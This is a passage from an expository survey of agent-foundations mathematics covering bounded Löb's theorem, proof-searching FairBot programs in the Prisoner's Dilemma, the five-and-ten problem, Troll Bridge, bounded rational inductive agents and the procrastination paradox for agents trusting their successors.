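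In the other direction, the proofs are probably long. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives the simplest form of Pudlák's conjecture. Let T⁺ be T with the added axiom that T is consistent. The conjecture is that T has no polynomial-length proofs that T⁺ has no contradictions up to length n. A general version of the conjecture would imply that P ≠ NP, so proving it is likely to be very hard. Adding a true axiom that T cannot prove does not always make the proofs long, since Pavel Hrubeš constructed such axioms for which T still has polynomial-length proofs that the enlarged system has no contradictions up to length n.

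A theory T can prove that it has a short proof of each of its finite consistency statements Con(n) and still not prove its own consistency. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes an efficient program that takes a number n and writes out a T-proof of Con(n). A very weak theory of arithmetic proves that the program always works, so T proves "for every n, T proves Con(n)". By Gödel's theorem, however, T does not prove "for every n, Con(n)". To derive the second statement from the first, T would need the general principle that whatever it proves is true.

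T⁺ does have enough of this principle to justify the step. So T⁺ cannot prove, for any program, that the program always writes out T-proofs of the finite consistency of T⁺. If T⁺ could prove this, it could also prove its own consistency.

### Löb's theorem returns when the budget varies

PA proves □ₖφ → φ for each particular k. But the single sentence "for all k, □ₖφ → φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ, which, by Löb's theorem, PA proves only if it proves φ. So the fact that every proof is finite does not help an agent that does not know in advance how long the proofs it relies on will be.

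Critch's theorem of 2016, Parametric Bounded Löb, extends this to statements that change along with the budget. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be the budget for proofs of p(k). Suppose the system proves

for all k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)

Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for all k above k̂. If p(k) is the same sentence φ for every k, this is Löb's theorem.

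Critch requires the budget f(k) to grow faster than E(c log k) for every positive constant c, where E(n) is the number of symbols the system needs to verify a proof of n symbols. Verifying a proof mostly consists of comparing strings, so Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system. In that case f only has to grow faster than log k, as √k and (log k)² both do.

The proof follows Löb's, with a count of the symbols at each step. To keep the count simple, let f(k) be k, let E(n) be n², and let g be the fourth root of k, rounded down.

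1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a statement ψ(k) that is provably equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols, then p(k)".
2. Reason inside the system, and suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols. By the equivalence, "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols, then p(k)" has a proof that is longer only by a multiple of log k. By verifying the proof of ψ(k), the system can also prove "ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols", using about g² symbols, or √k. Joining the two gives a proof of p(k). For large k the combined proof has fewer than k symbols, so p(k) is true by assumption.
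3. The system has now proved that for all large k, if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols, then p(k). This is equivalent to ψ(k), so the system has proved ψ(k) for all large k.
4. The proof in step 3 has a fixed length, since it covers all large k at once. To prove ψ(k) for one particular k, we only need to add a few lines that put k in, which takes a multiple of log k symbols. For large k the result is shorter than g. The system can prove this as well, so it proves that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols.
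5. By step 3, p(k) is true for all large k.

For example, if k is a trillion, g is 1,000. Verifying a proof of 1,000 symbols takes a million symbols, far below the budget, and writing k takes only 40 binary digits. The growth condition comes from steps 2 and 4, which require the small budget g to exceed a multiple of log k and E(g) to fit within f(k).

### Two programs that search for proofs about each other

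In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduces FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. PA proves that if there is a PA proof that two FairBots cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so they do cooperate.

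This FairBot may have to search forever. FairBotₖ is a version that defects if it finds no proof of at most k symbols. Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate when k is large enough. Many people expect them to defect, because each copy seems to need a proof about the other's search, which needs a proof about its own search, and so on until the limit is reached. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument.

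Let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The system can prove this implication for all k at once by following the code. Parametric Bounded Löb, with f(k) equal to k, then gives a single proof that p(k) is true for all k above some threshold. For any particular large k, substituting k into this proof gives a proof of p(k) well within the k-symbol limit, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. This avoids an infinite regress because the proof relies on general facts about the search and does not retrace it.

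When k is very small, both copies defect, because a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and p(k) alone would exceed the budget.

If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBotₖ, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate. It can also achieve mutual cooperation with a program that isn't an exact copy of itself. Critch extended the result to any two programs that cooperate when they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, provided each program's budget includes an allowance for the length of the other's code. If verifying a proof takes a number of symbols proportional to its length, an allowance slightly above 6ℓ² symbols is enough for an opponent whose code has ℓ symbols.

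### A gap in the published proof

In 2026, Levine had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, audit a list of open problems in the mathematics of AI safety. While checking a problem about bounded versions of Löb's theorem, the model found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

The theorem needs a condition that Levine calls "internal domination". The name suggests that f(k) must outgrow the other bounds and that the system must be able to prove that it does. Step 2 of the proof relies on this to conclude, inside the system, that the combined proof fits within the budget.

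An example shows that the theorem fails without such a condition. Let p(k) be the statement "no number up to k is the code of a PA proof of 0=1", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. Since PA is consistent, f(k) always equals k, so it grows fast enough. PA proves that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true, because if p(k) were false, f(k) would be 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. By the original theorem, PA would then prove that p(k) holds for all large k. That amounts to proving PA's consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

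The gap does not undermine the result about FairBotₖ, at least in systems where verifying a proof takes polynomially many steps. The budget there is k, and PA can prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. Levine notes that the argument for cooperation also needed a repair, and asks for someone to establish internal domination for a specific system and work out the threshold.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, carry out much of this for a concrete system. The system is PA with two extra constants, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. They wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An earlier Lean version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs and, according to Levine, used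 a purpose-built proof calculus.

Critch had assumed that the work needed to verify a proof inside the system is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove that it is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length, a result that took 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. This weaker bound is enough because the theorem's proof only requires verifying proofs whose length is about a power of log k. They conclude that two copies of FairBotₖ, which they call DupocBot, cooperate for all sufficiently large k.

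They do not compute how large k must be, and a bound of degree 16 would not give a practical answer, because even ignoring constants, k does not permanently overtake (log₂ k)¹⁶ until it exceeds 10³². The true threshold may be far smaller, since nothing suggests that verification really requires that much work. As a first step, Levine proposes running a proof search for two specific programs in a weak system and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate. It is also open whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the programs' code.

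### Proving that a search has failed

When FairBotₖ finds a proof, checking that proof is enough to establish what it will do. When it finds none, we have to show that no proof of at most k symbols exists. The finite check described above always gives a proof of this, but that proof may be longer than k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues show that a program searching for short proofs about its own behavior sometimes cannot find one that shows what it will do. Their program AntiBot, a version of the liar sentence D, looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the system would have proved a falsehood. So AntiBot defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows this.

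FairBotₖ faces this difficulty whenever its opponent cooperates only because a search of its own has failed. The table gives its results against five opponents:

| Opponent's rule | FairBotₖ | Opponent | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | All large k |
| Always defect | Defects | Defects | Every k |
| The same as FairBotₖ | Cooperates | Cooperates | All large k |
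| Cooperate unless a proof of at most k symbols shows that the other player defects | Defects | Cooperates | Every k |
| Cooperate unless a proof of at most k symbols shows that the other player is one particular third program | Unknown | Cooperates | Every k |

The result in the fourth row answers a question that had been open since 2022. The opponent's rule is FairBotₖ's rule with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. The proof system treats the two constants symmetrically, so exchanging them in any proof gives another proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs take opposite actions. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBotₖ defects and its opponent cooperates. Both sentences the programs try to prove are therefore true, but neither has a proof of at most k symbols.

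No such symmetry helps in the last row. FairBotₖ is not the third program, so the opponent's search fails and the opponent cooperates. FairBotₖ will cooperate if it finds a proof of this, which means proving in at most k symbols that the opponent's own k-symbol search fails.

A system that proves a contradiction can prove any sentence in a few more lines. So if a particular false sentence has no proof of at most k symbols, the system has no proof of a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols. A proof that the opponent's search fails would therefore give the system a proof, about k symbols long, that it cannot derive a contradiction in about k symbols. Pudlák's bounds leave open whether a proof that short exists. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem. Of the 78 pairings among their main twelve programs, they decide 69 and show that the other nine depend on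 questions at least as hard as this one.

The problem also affects a more selective program from 2014, PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This lets it take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. The original PrudentBot makes the second check in a stronger system, PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent. In the version by Duclaux and colleagues, all searches use the same system and the same budget. Two copies of this version cooperate if the required proofs that a search has failed fit within the budget, and otherwise defect.

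A larger budget would remove the difficulty. By Pudlák's polynomial bound, PA can prove "if this sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, then it is true" with a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of k. If the sentence is false and easy to refute, PA can combine this result with the refutation to prove that a search limited to k symbols will fail. So a program with a sufficiently larger budget than its opponent can prove that the opponent's search will fail. The unsolved cases arise because the two programs have equal budgets.

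### Exact statements about a limited search

The budget k is an exact cutoff, unlike the margins and ramps in the earlier constructions. With those, an agent may be unable to tell which side of a threshold its own probability is on when the two are equal or very close. □ₖφ is true exactly when φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and for every k the agent's own axioms are enough to prove or refute it. The agent may not find that proof or refutation within its budget, but an agent with the same axioms and a large enough budget can.

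This difference explains why Löb's theorem still holds when proof length is limited but fails for degrees of belief. In the probabilistic version of the argument, the belief about a belief was slightly weaker than the original, so the argument always narrowly failed. In step 2 of the bounded proof, the system goes from "ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols" to a proof of that exact sentence, with the same g. The new proof is longer, but it fits within the budget for p(k). An agent with limited time can therefore still reason about itself precisely enough for Löb's theorem to apply.

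Precision also settles cases that the probabilistic constructions leave open. The sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" is a truth-teller, since it is true exactly when it has a proof of at most k symbols. Self-describing probability assignments can differ on a truth-teller, and so can reflective oracles. But for each k, the length of the shortest proof determines whether the FairBotₖ sentence is true.

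## Agents that cannot be certain of their own next choice

Löb's theorem leads two copies of FairBotₖ to cooperate, but it can also lead an agent to choose the smaller of two sums of money. An agent chooses between options by considering what would happen if it took each one. If it can work out in advance which one it will take, it has to reason about actions that it knows it will not take. Exact self-knowledge is a problem here too, though it now concerns the agent's next action rather than its probabilities.

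### Choosing $5 over $10

An agent that wants as much money as possible must choose between $5 and $10. The wiki entry *5-and-10* informally describes how the agent can go wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the $5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, and concludes that the $5 must be worth more.

Demski and Garrabrant make the problem precise with an agent that knows its own code. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if it takes $10, it gets y", where x and y can each be $0, $5 or $10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though this rule looks safe.

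Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof that is short enough for the agent to find. The agent then takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S has a proof that the agent can find, S is true. PA can prove this by following the agent's code.
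5. By Löb's theorem, in its version for limited searches, PA proves S. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

S is true, so the proof in PA has not led to a false conclusion. The agent errs by treating "if it takes $10, it gets $0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Thinking longer does not help, because the agent's own choice makes S true.

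This agent is biased, since any suitable proof makes it take the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both options pay and take the better one. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But Vladimir Slepnev points out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that spurious proofs can be shorter. If a long calculation has to run before the $10 is paid out, the genuine proof has to include that calculation, which a spurious proof can leave out.

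Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the problem to the agent's knowledge of its own search order. The agent needs this knowledge to infer "the agent will act on this proof" from "a proof exists". If that inference were always valid, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

### Why doubt is not enough

An agent could use probabilities instead of proofs, and judge each option by the payoff it expects given that it takes that option. If it is certain that it will not take the $10, the expected payoff for taking the $10 is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by a probability of 0.

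A little doubt about its next choice lets an agent calculate the expected value of each action without dividing by zero, but the results can still be wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that can take $5 or $10 and will take the $10 only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Given that it takes the $10, the agent expects to be damaged. If it puts the cost of damage at $20, taking the $10 appears to be worth −$10, so it takes the $5. The agent avoids the $10 only because it associates taking it with being damaged, and that association holds only because it avoids the $10.

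Experience may not correct the mistake either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an agent that gets its expectations from a logical inductor will, with some logical inductors, take the $5 every day. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money. It bets that taking the $5 will yield $5 and that taking the $10 would yield less, and each bet is called off if the agent takes the other option. The agent takes the $5, so the trader's bet about the $5 is accurate and its bet about the $10 is called off. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day.

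A participant in the discussion pointed out that the example fails if the inductor gives probability 1 to what it has already proved, since the payoffs are easy to prove. The difficulty remains when the agent must learn the payoffs from experience. Another participant suggested forcing the market to give every action at least a small probability. Someone replied that the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes.

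### Acting at random

Under ε-exploration, the agent picks an option at random with a small probability ε, such as 1%, and otherwise takes the option with the highest expected payoff. The agent therefore sometimes takes the $10 at random, so the trader's bet about the $10 sometimes counts, and the trader loses it. Garrabrant's agent converges to taking the $10 in all but a proportion ε of its choices.

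The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. To keep exploration unpredictable, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it is about to do.

An agent that keeps exploring will eventually try every action, including disastrous ones. A less obvious problem is that exploration shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. Garrabrant gives an example in which the agent also gets a large reward for being *predicted* to take the $5. Suppose the predictor has exactly the same information as the agent, and the reward is $100 times the predicted probability that the agent takes the $5. An agent that almost always takes the $5 gets about $105 each time. When it explores by taking the $10, the prediction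 is the same as usual, so it gets about $110. It therefore learns to take the $10. The prediction changes to match, and the agent ends up with little more than $10.

### Refusing to settle the choice in advance

An agent can also keep its next action open without acting at random. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes "playing chicken with the universe", a rule that Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov developed. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will *not* take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. To check this, the agent needs an idealised device that determines whether PA proves a given sentence.

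If PA is sound, the agent never has to act on its rule. A proof that it will not take the $10 would make it take the $10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So there is no such proof, and the agent cannot use one to derive absurd claims about the $10. Unlike ε-exploration, the rule never leads to a bad action.

In a simple model studied by Benson-Tilsen, agents go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and accept the first one they can prove. Benson-Tilsen proved that the only order that guarantees the best choice, whatever the actual payoffs are, starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it will not take an action, it could prove anything about that action's payoff, so it would accept the highest possible payoff and could not dismiss the action.

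Benson-Tilsen was still not satisfied with the rule, because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule may be weaker for agents that use probabilities. With Christiano's self-describing assignment, a threat to take any action that has probability 0 may raise that action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

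### Coarse self-models

People choose the $10 without acting at random or threatening to defy their own predictions. One suggestion, from an online discussion of embedded agents, is that they can do this because they predict themselves only roughly. An artificial agent could do the same with a low-resolution simulation of its own behaviour, an "approximate self", much as someone planning a conversation imagines what a reasonable person might say.

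An agent with limited resources cannot have a complete model of itself. Demski and Garrabrant observe that such a model would have to be as big as the whole agent. It would also have too little time to run. Suppose the agent considers every 20-bit program, about a million in all, and runs each for a fixed number of steps. A program that models the agent would then have to predict a calculation about a million times longer than its own.

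No one has shown that a coarse self-model leads to good choices. To use one, the agent must estimate the results of its own calculations without doing them, so the proposal depends on a good theory of logical uncertainty. A coarse model could also repeat the cosmic-ray mistake if it gave every action some probability but associated the unusual ones with a malfunction.

The theorems about self-prediction mostly concern idealised agents. Agents with a reflective oracle can predict the exact probabilities of their own actions, but the oracle has no obvious counterpart for agents with limited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter's variant of AIXI also predicts its own actions, but they found it hard to guarantee anything useful about those actions, so they analysed the worst case.

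Coarse self-prediction has practical uses. Some reinforcement learning systems choose actions by slowly searching possible futures, then train a fast model to imitate the results and narrow later searches. Wyeth and colleagues describe the self-predicting agent Self-AIXI as an extreme case of this technique. Meulemans and colleagues compare their own self-predicting agents to current AI agents built on foundation models, which predict both actions and observations. These comparisons suggest that self-prediction is useful, but they do not show that making the prediction coarse solves the five-and-ten problem.

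### Troll Bridge

PA cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in PA cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that the agent will not take the $10, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take it. The rule can therefore keep an option possible in the agent's reasoning only through cases where PA is inconsistent. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows how relying on such cases can go wrong.

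An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and that outcome is worth −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. In a simple case, the agent crosses if it finds a PA proof that crossing yields 10, and otherwise wades through the stream. The following argument can then be formalized in PA.

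1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It must have found a proof of "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". PA can check that the search succeeded, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
3. PA then proves both that the agent gets 10 and that it gets −10, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
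5. So if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", that sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

The agent takes the stream, which is understandable because it crosses only if it can prove that crossing is safe, and it cannot prove that PA is consistent. Demski was troubled by the agent's certainty that the bridge *would* have blown up. The agent treats its own crossing as proof that its logic is faulty.

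A reader defended the agent with a shorter argument. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. Demski accepted that this reasoning is not obviously wrong, but replied that an agent should work out an action's consequences before deciding whether only a faulty agent would take it. A chess player should not reject a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate because only bad players risk their queens and a bad player would bungle the moves that follow.

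### Why probability and exploration do not help

The shorter argument does not justify avoiding the bridge if the agent can weigh risks. In the probabilistic version, the agent takes the option with the higher expected payoff and chooses the stream in a tie. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

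Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The agent is certain of everything PA proves, so it cannot have expected more from crossing than from the stream. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. Thus, if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent does not cross.

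Löb's theorem fails for degrees of belief, but this argument applies it only to proofs, and the agent's probabilities then follow the proofs. The size of the payoffs hardly matters. If the explosion meant a loss of only one millionth of a unit, crossing would be worthwhile unless the chance of a safe crossing were below about one in ten million, yet the agent would still refuse to cross. It would refuse even without knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs, as long as it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

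Random exploration seems likely to help, because an agent that sometimes crosses should discover that the bridge holds. But exploring is also a reason to cross other than that crossing is a good idea, so Demski lets the troll punish it too. *Troll Bridge* connects the chicken rule to exploration through a series of small changes:

- Take an action if PA proves that you will not take it.
- Take an action if you give it probability 0.
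- Take an action if you give it a probability below ε.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

The proof is nearly the same as before. If PA proves that crossing yields −10, the agent crosses only by exploring or because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. Demski adds, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian argument and stops.

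A simple reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards without logical reasoning, can also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration. But if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses, gets the reward and keeps crossing, whereas no amount of initial optimism makes the agent that reasons logically cross.

### Ways past the troll

One reader objected that the argument depends on arbitrary details of the agent's code, such as what it does by default. Demski replied that one can adjust the troll to match the agent. For example, if the agent crosses in a tie, the troll can treat a tie as a bad reason to cross too.

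The agent could also follow proofs only loosely, so that a proof that crossing is bad would not make it certain that crossing is bad. This can block the argument, but Demski's later *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) calls the approach unprincipled. Following proofs more closely normally improves an agent's beliefs, but here it would make the agent's decision much worse.

Demski prefers to distinguish between what the agent expects *given* that it crosses and what it expects *would* happen if it crossed. Suppose the agent acts on the second kind of expectation and expects 10 from crossing. Even if PA proved that crossing yields −10, that expectation could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because it expected a good result, the troll would do nothing, and the agent would get 10. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore not make crossing bad, so the argument from Löb's theorem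 fails. Without such a proof, the first kind of expectation can also be 10, which matters because Demski argues that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose two kinds of expectation differ in real situations.

This idea is promising, but Demski has not constructed an agent that works this way. As a reader objected, fixing the agent's expectation at 10 does not solve the problem. The agent needs a way to learn what its actions would lead to without making the Löbian argument work again. Dropping the chicken rule does not solve the problem either, because the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem would return, and these are far more common than trolls. Demski also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents with this weakness.

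### Agents that test promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) define a reward only for the option an agent takes, so they don't have to ask what an untaken option would have yielded. Their bounded rational inductive agents (BRIAs) face a series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option, states an estimate of its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

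The agent gets advice from a set of hypotheses, which are programs with limited computing time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a BRIA if it meets two conditions:

- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It must test the hypothesis by following its recommendation infinitely often. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward in the tests minus the total it promised, must tend to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

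A BRIA solves the five-and-ten problem in the long run. Suppose the $5 is a reward of 0.5 and the $10 is a reward of 1. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" is always correct, so its record never falls below 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate is therefore 1. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, so it must take the $10 in almost every round. A hypothesis that promises a low reward for the $10 can't stop the agent from taking it, because only hypotheses that promise high rewards can influence the agent's choice.

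The criterion also handles a version of the liar paradox for choices. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this round, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both payoffs and always took the larger would choose B if it were going to choose A, and A if it were going to choose B. For a BRIA, the 1 that B would have paid never matters, because B pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. The hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent's average reward must reach at least 0.5. This requires the proportion of rounds in which it takes A to approach 100%.

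### How an auction selects the advice

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA that holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit.

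In the example with A and B, suppose a false hypothesis always recommends B and promises 1, and its allowance in round n is 1/n. It receives about 14.4 over the first million rounds. Once the honest hypothesis can bid 0.5, each win uses up at least 0.5 of the false one's allowance and earns it nothing, so it wins fewer than 30 of those rounds. The agent never stops testing it, but the tests become rarer, whereas ε-exploration continues at a fixed rate.

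The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses have. If a hypothesis could carry out the agent's whole calculation, it could always recommend an option the agent was not going to take, and promise a reward of 1 whenever the agent's estimate was lower. The agent would never test that hypothesis, and so would violate the coverage condition. The agent's self-knowledge is therefore imprecise, because no hypothesis it considers can fully reproduce its reasoning.

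### What the criterion guarantees

If a BRIA's hypotheses can identify an option that guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent's average reward eventually reaches that amount. So no one can keep extracting money from a BRIA that could walk away. A similar result covers options whose rewards are random or only look random to a reasoner with limited computing time. Suppose one option gives a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, and the other gives 0.6. If the digits look random to such a reasoner, the agent learns to take the 0.6, because the digits average only 0.5.

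These guarantees also suggest how a BRIA would deal with the troll. If the bridge holds whenever the agent crosses, the agent receives the reward predicted by a hypothesis that recommends crossing, and it learns to cross. A proof that crossing is bad does not by itself determine the agent's choice. If the troll punishes every test, the agent stays away because it has lost rewards by crossing.

Two BRIAs that repeatedly face a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can learn to cooperate, even though each aims only for its reward in the current round. This can happen if, whenever one agent tests defection, the other also defects, so defection builds a record of low rewards. The BRIA criterion permits cooperation but does not require it, because two BRIAs can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself regardless of what the other does.

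Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately do not require the agent to minimise regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best option would have earned. In one of their examples, an agent certain to take the first option earns 0.75, while the second would have earned it 1. An agent certain to take the second option earns 0.25 but has no regret, since the first would have earned it the same, so minimising regret in this example would mean earning as little as possible.

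The guarantees for BRIAs, like those of logical induction, hold only in the long run and do not constrain any single decision. They also depend on the chosen set of hypotheses. Because the agent has to test any hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the agent estimates, the criterion suits only settings in which mistakes are survivable. And since a BRIA considers only the current round's reward, the criterion gives no guidance on decisions whose effects come later, such as whether to build a successor.

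## Whether an agent can trust its successors

An agent that builds a successor, or just keeps running, leaves later decisions to a reasoner whose choices it cannot fully predict. It must still be confident that this reasoner will apply its intelligence to the same goals. Demski and Garrabrant describe this trust as Vingean reflection. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from trusting a successor with the same axioms. A simple task shows that an agent can also trust its successor too readily.

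Suppose an agent must make sure that a button eventually gets pressed, no matter when. A different agent is in charge each day, and it can either press the button or leave it to the next day's agent. Each agent would rather not press the button if it is sure that a later agent will.

### The procrastination paradox

Let Tₙ be the theory that the agent on day n uses for its proofs. If Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, the agent leaves it alone. Otherwise it presses. Suppose that every theory includes PA and proves that the next one is sound, so that Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. The agent on day n can then reason as follows:

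1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it leaves the button alone, Tₙ₊₁ has proved that some agent after it will press. Since Tₙ₊₁ is sound, some agent after it will press.
3. Either way, a later agent presses the button.

So Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, and the agent on day n does nothing. The same is true on every other day, so nobody ever presses it.

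The theories are unsound because each proves something false, but they can still be consistent. Someone who watches the button for a million days learns only that nobody has pressed it yet, which does not contradict "someone will press it eventually". Demski and Garrabrant contrast this with the Löbian obstacle. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while those that do so without a reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and they put tasks off forever.

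### A day that never comes

The story proves the general theorem that if a program can list an infinite sequence of theories that extend PA, and each theory proves the next one sound, then none of them is true of the ordinary natural numbers, so any models they have are nonstandard.

We use the diagonal lemma to write the agents' rule as a formula of arithmetic. Each Tₙ proves that someone presses the button after day n. For every particular day, it also proves that nobody presses on that day, because PA can check the proof that led that day's agent not to press. If all these theorems are true together, someone presses the button on a day we could never reach by counting from day 1.

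ProofWiki's *Existence of Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic* shows that some number systems allow such a day. We add to PA a new name x and the axioms "x is not 0", "x is not 1", "x is not 2" and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy any finite set of these axioms, since x can stand for a number they don't mention. The compactness theorem states that if every finite part of a set of axioms has a model, the whole set does too. So some number system satisfies PA and all the new axioms. In that system, we cannot reach x from 0 by adding 1 a finite number of times.

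Such a system is nonstandard, but we can still add to x, double it or factor it. For the agents, x would be a date later than every day anyone will live through. Their theories are consistent only because they allow someone to press the button on such a date.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a consistent chain of this kind in 2013. Later that year, Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described a different chain, found with Christiano, whose theories are sound. Here Tₙ is PA plus one axiom:

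if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory. For any particular n, PA can check whether n is such a code. If ZFC is consistent, no n is, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The proof that the theories themselves are consistent has three steps:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then adds nothing, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on back to T₀. All of these are consistent.
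2. ZFC can carry out step 1 itself. It therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
3. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this by checking the contradiction. It would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and the other theories follow.

For goals of the form "this never happens", an agent only needs to trust that its successor's theory is consistent. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that the world is never destroyed, but the world was destroyed on day 500. If the world is computable, PA can prove that the world was destroyed by calculating events up to that day, so Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so an agent using Tₙ can accept its successor's conclusion. Each agent in an endless sequence can approve the next in this way. The method fails for the button because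 no finite calculation can refute "someone will press it eventually".

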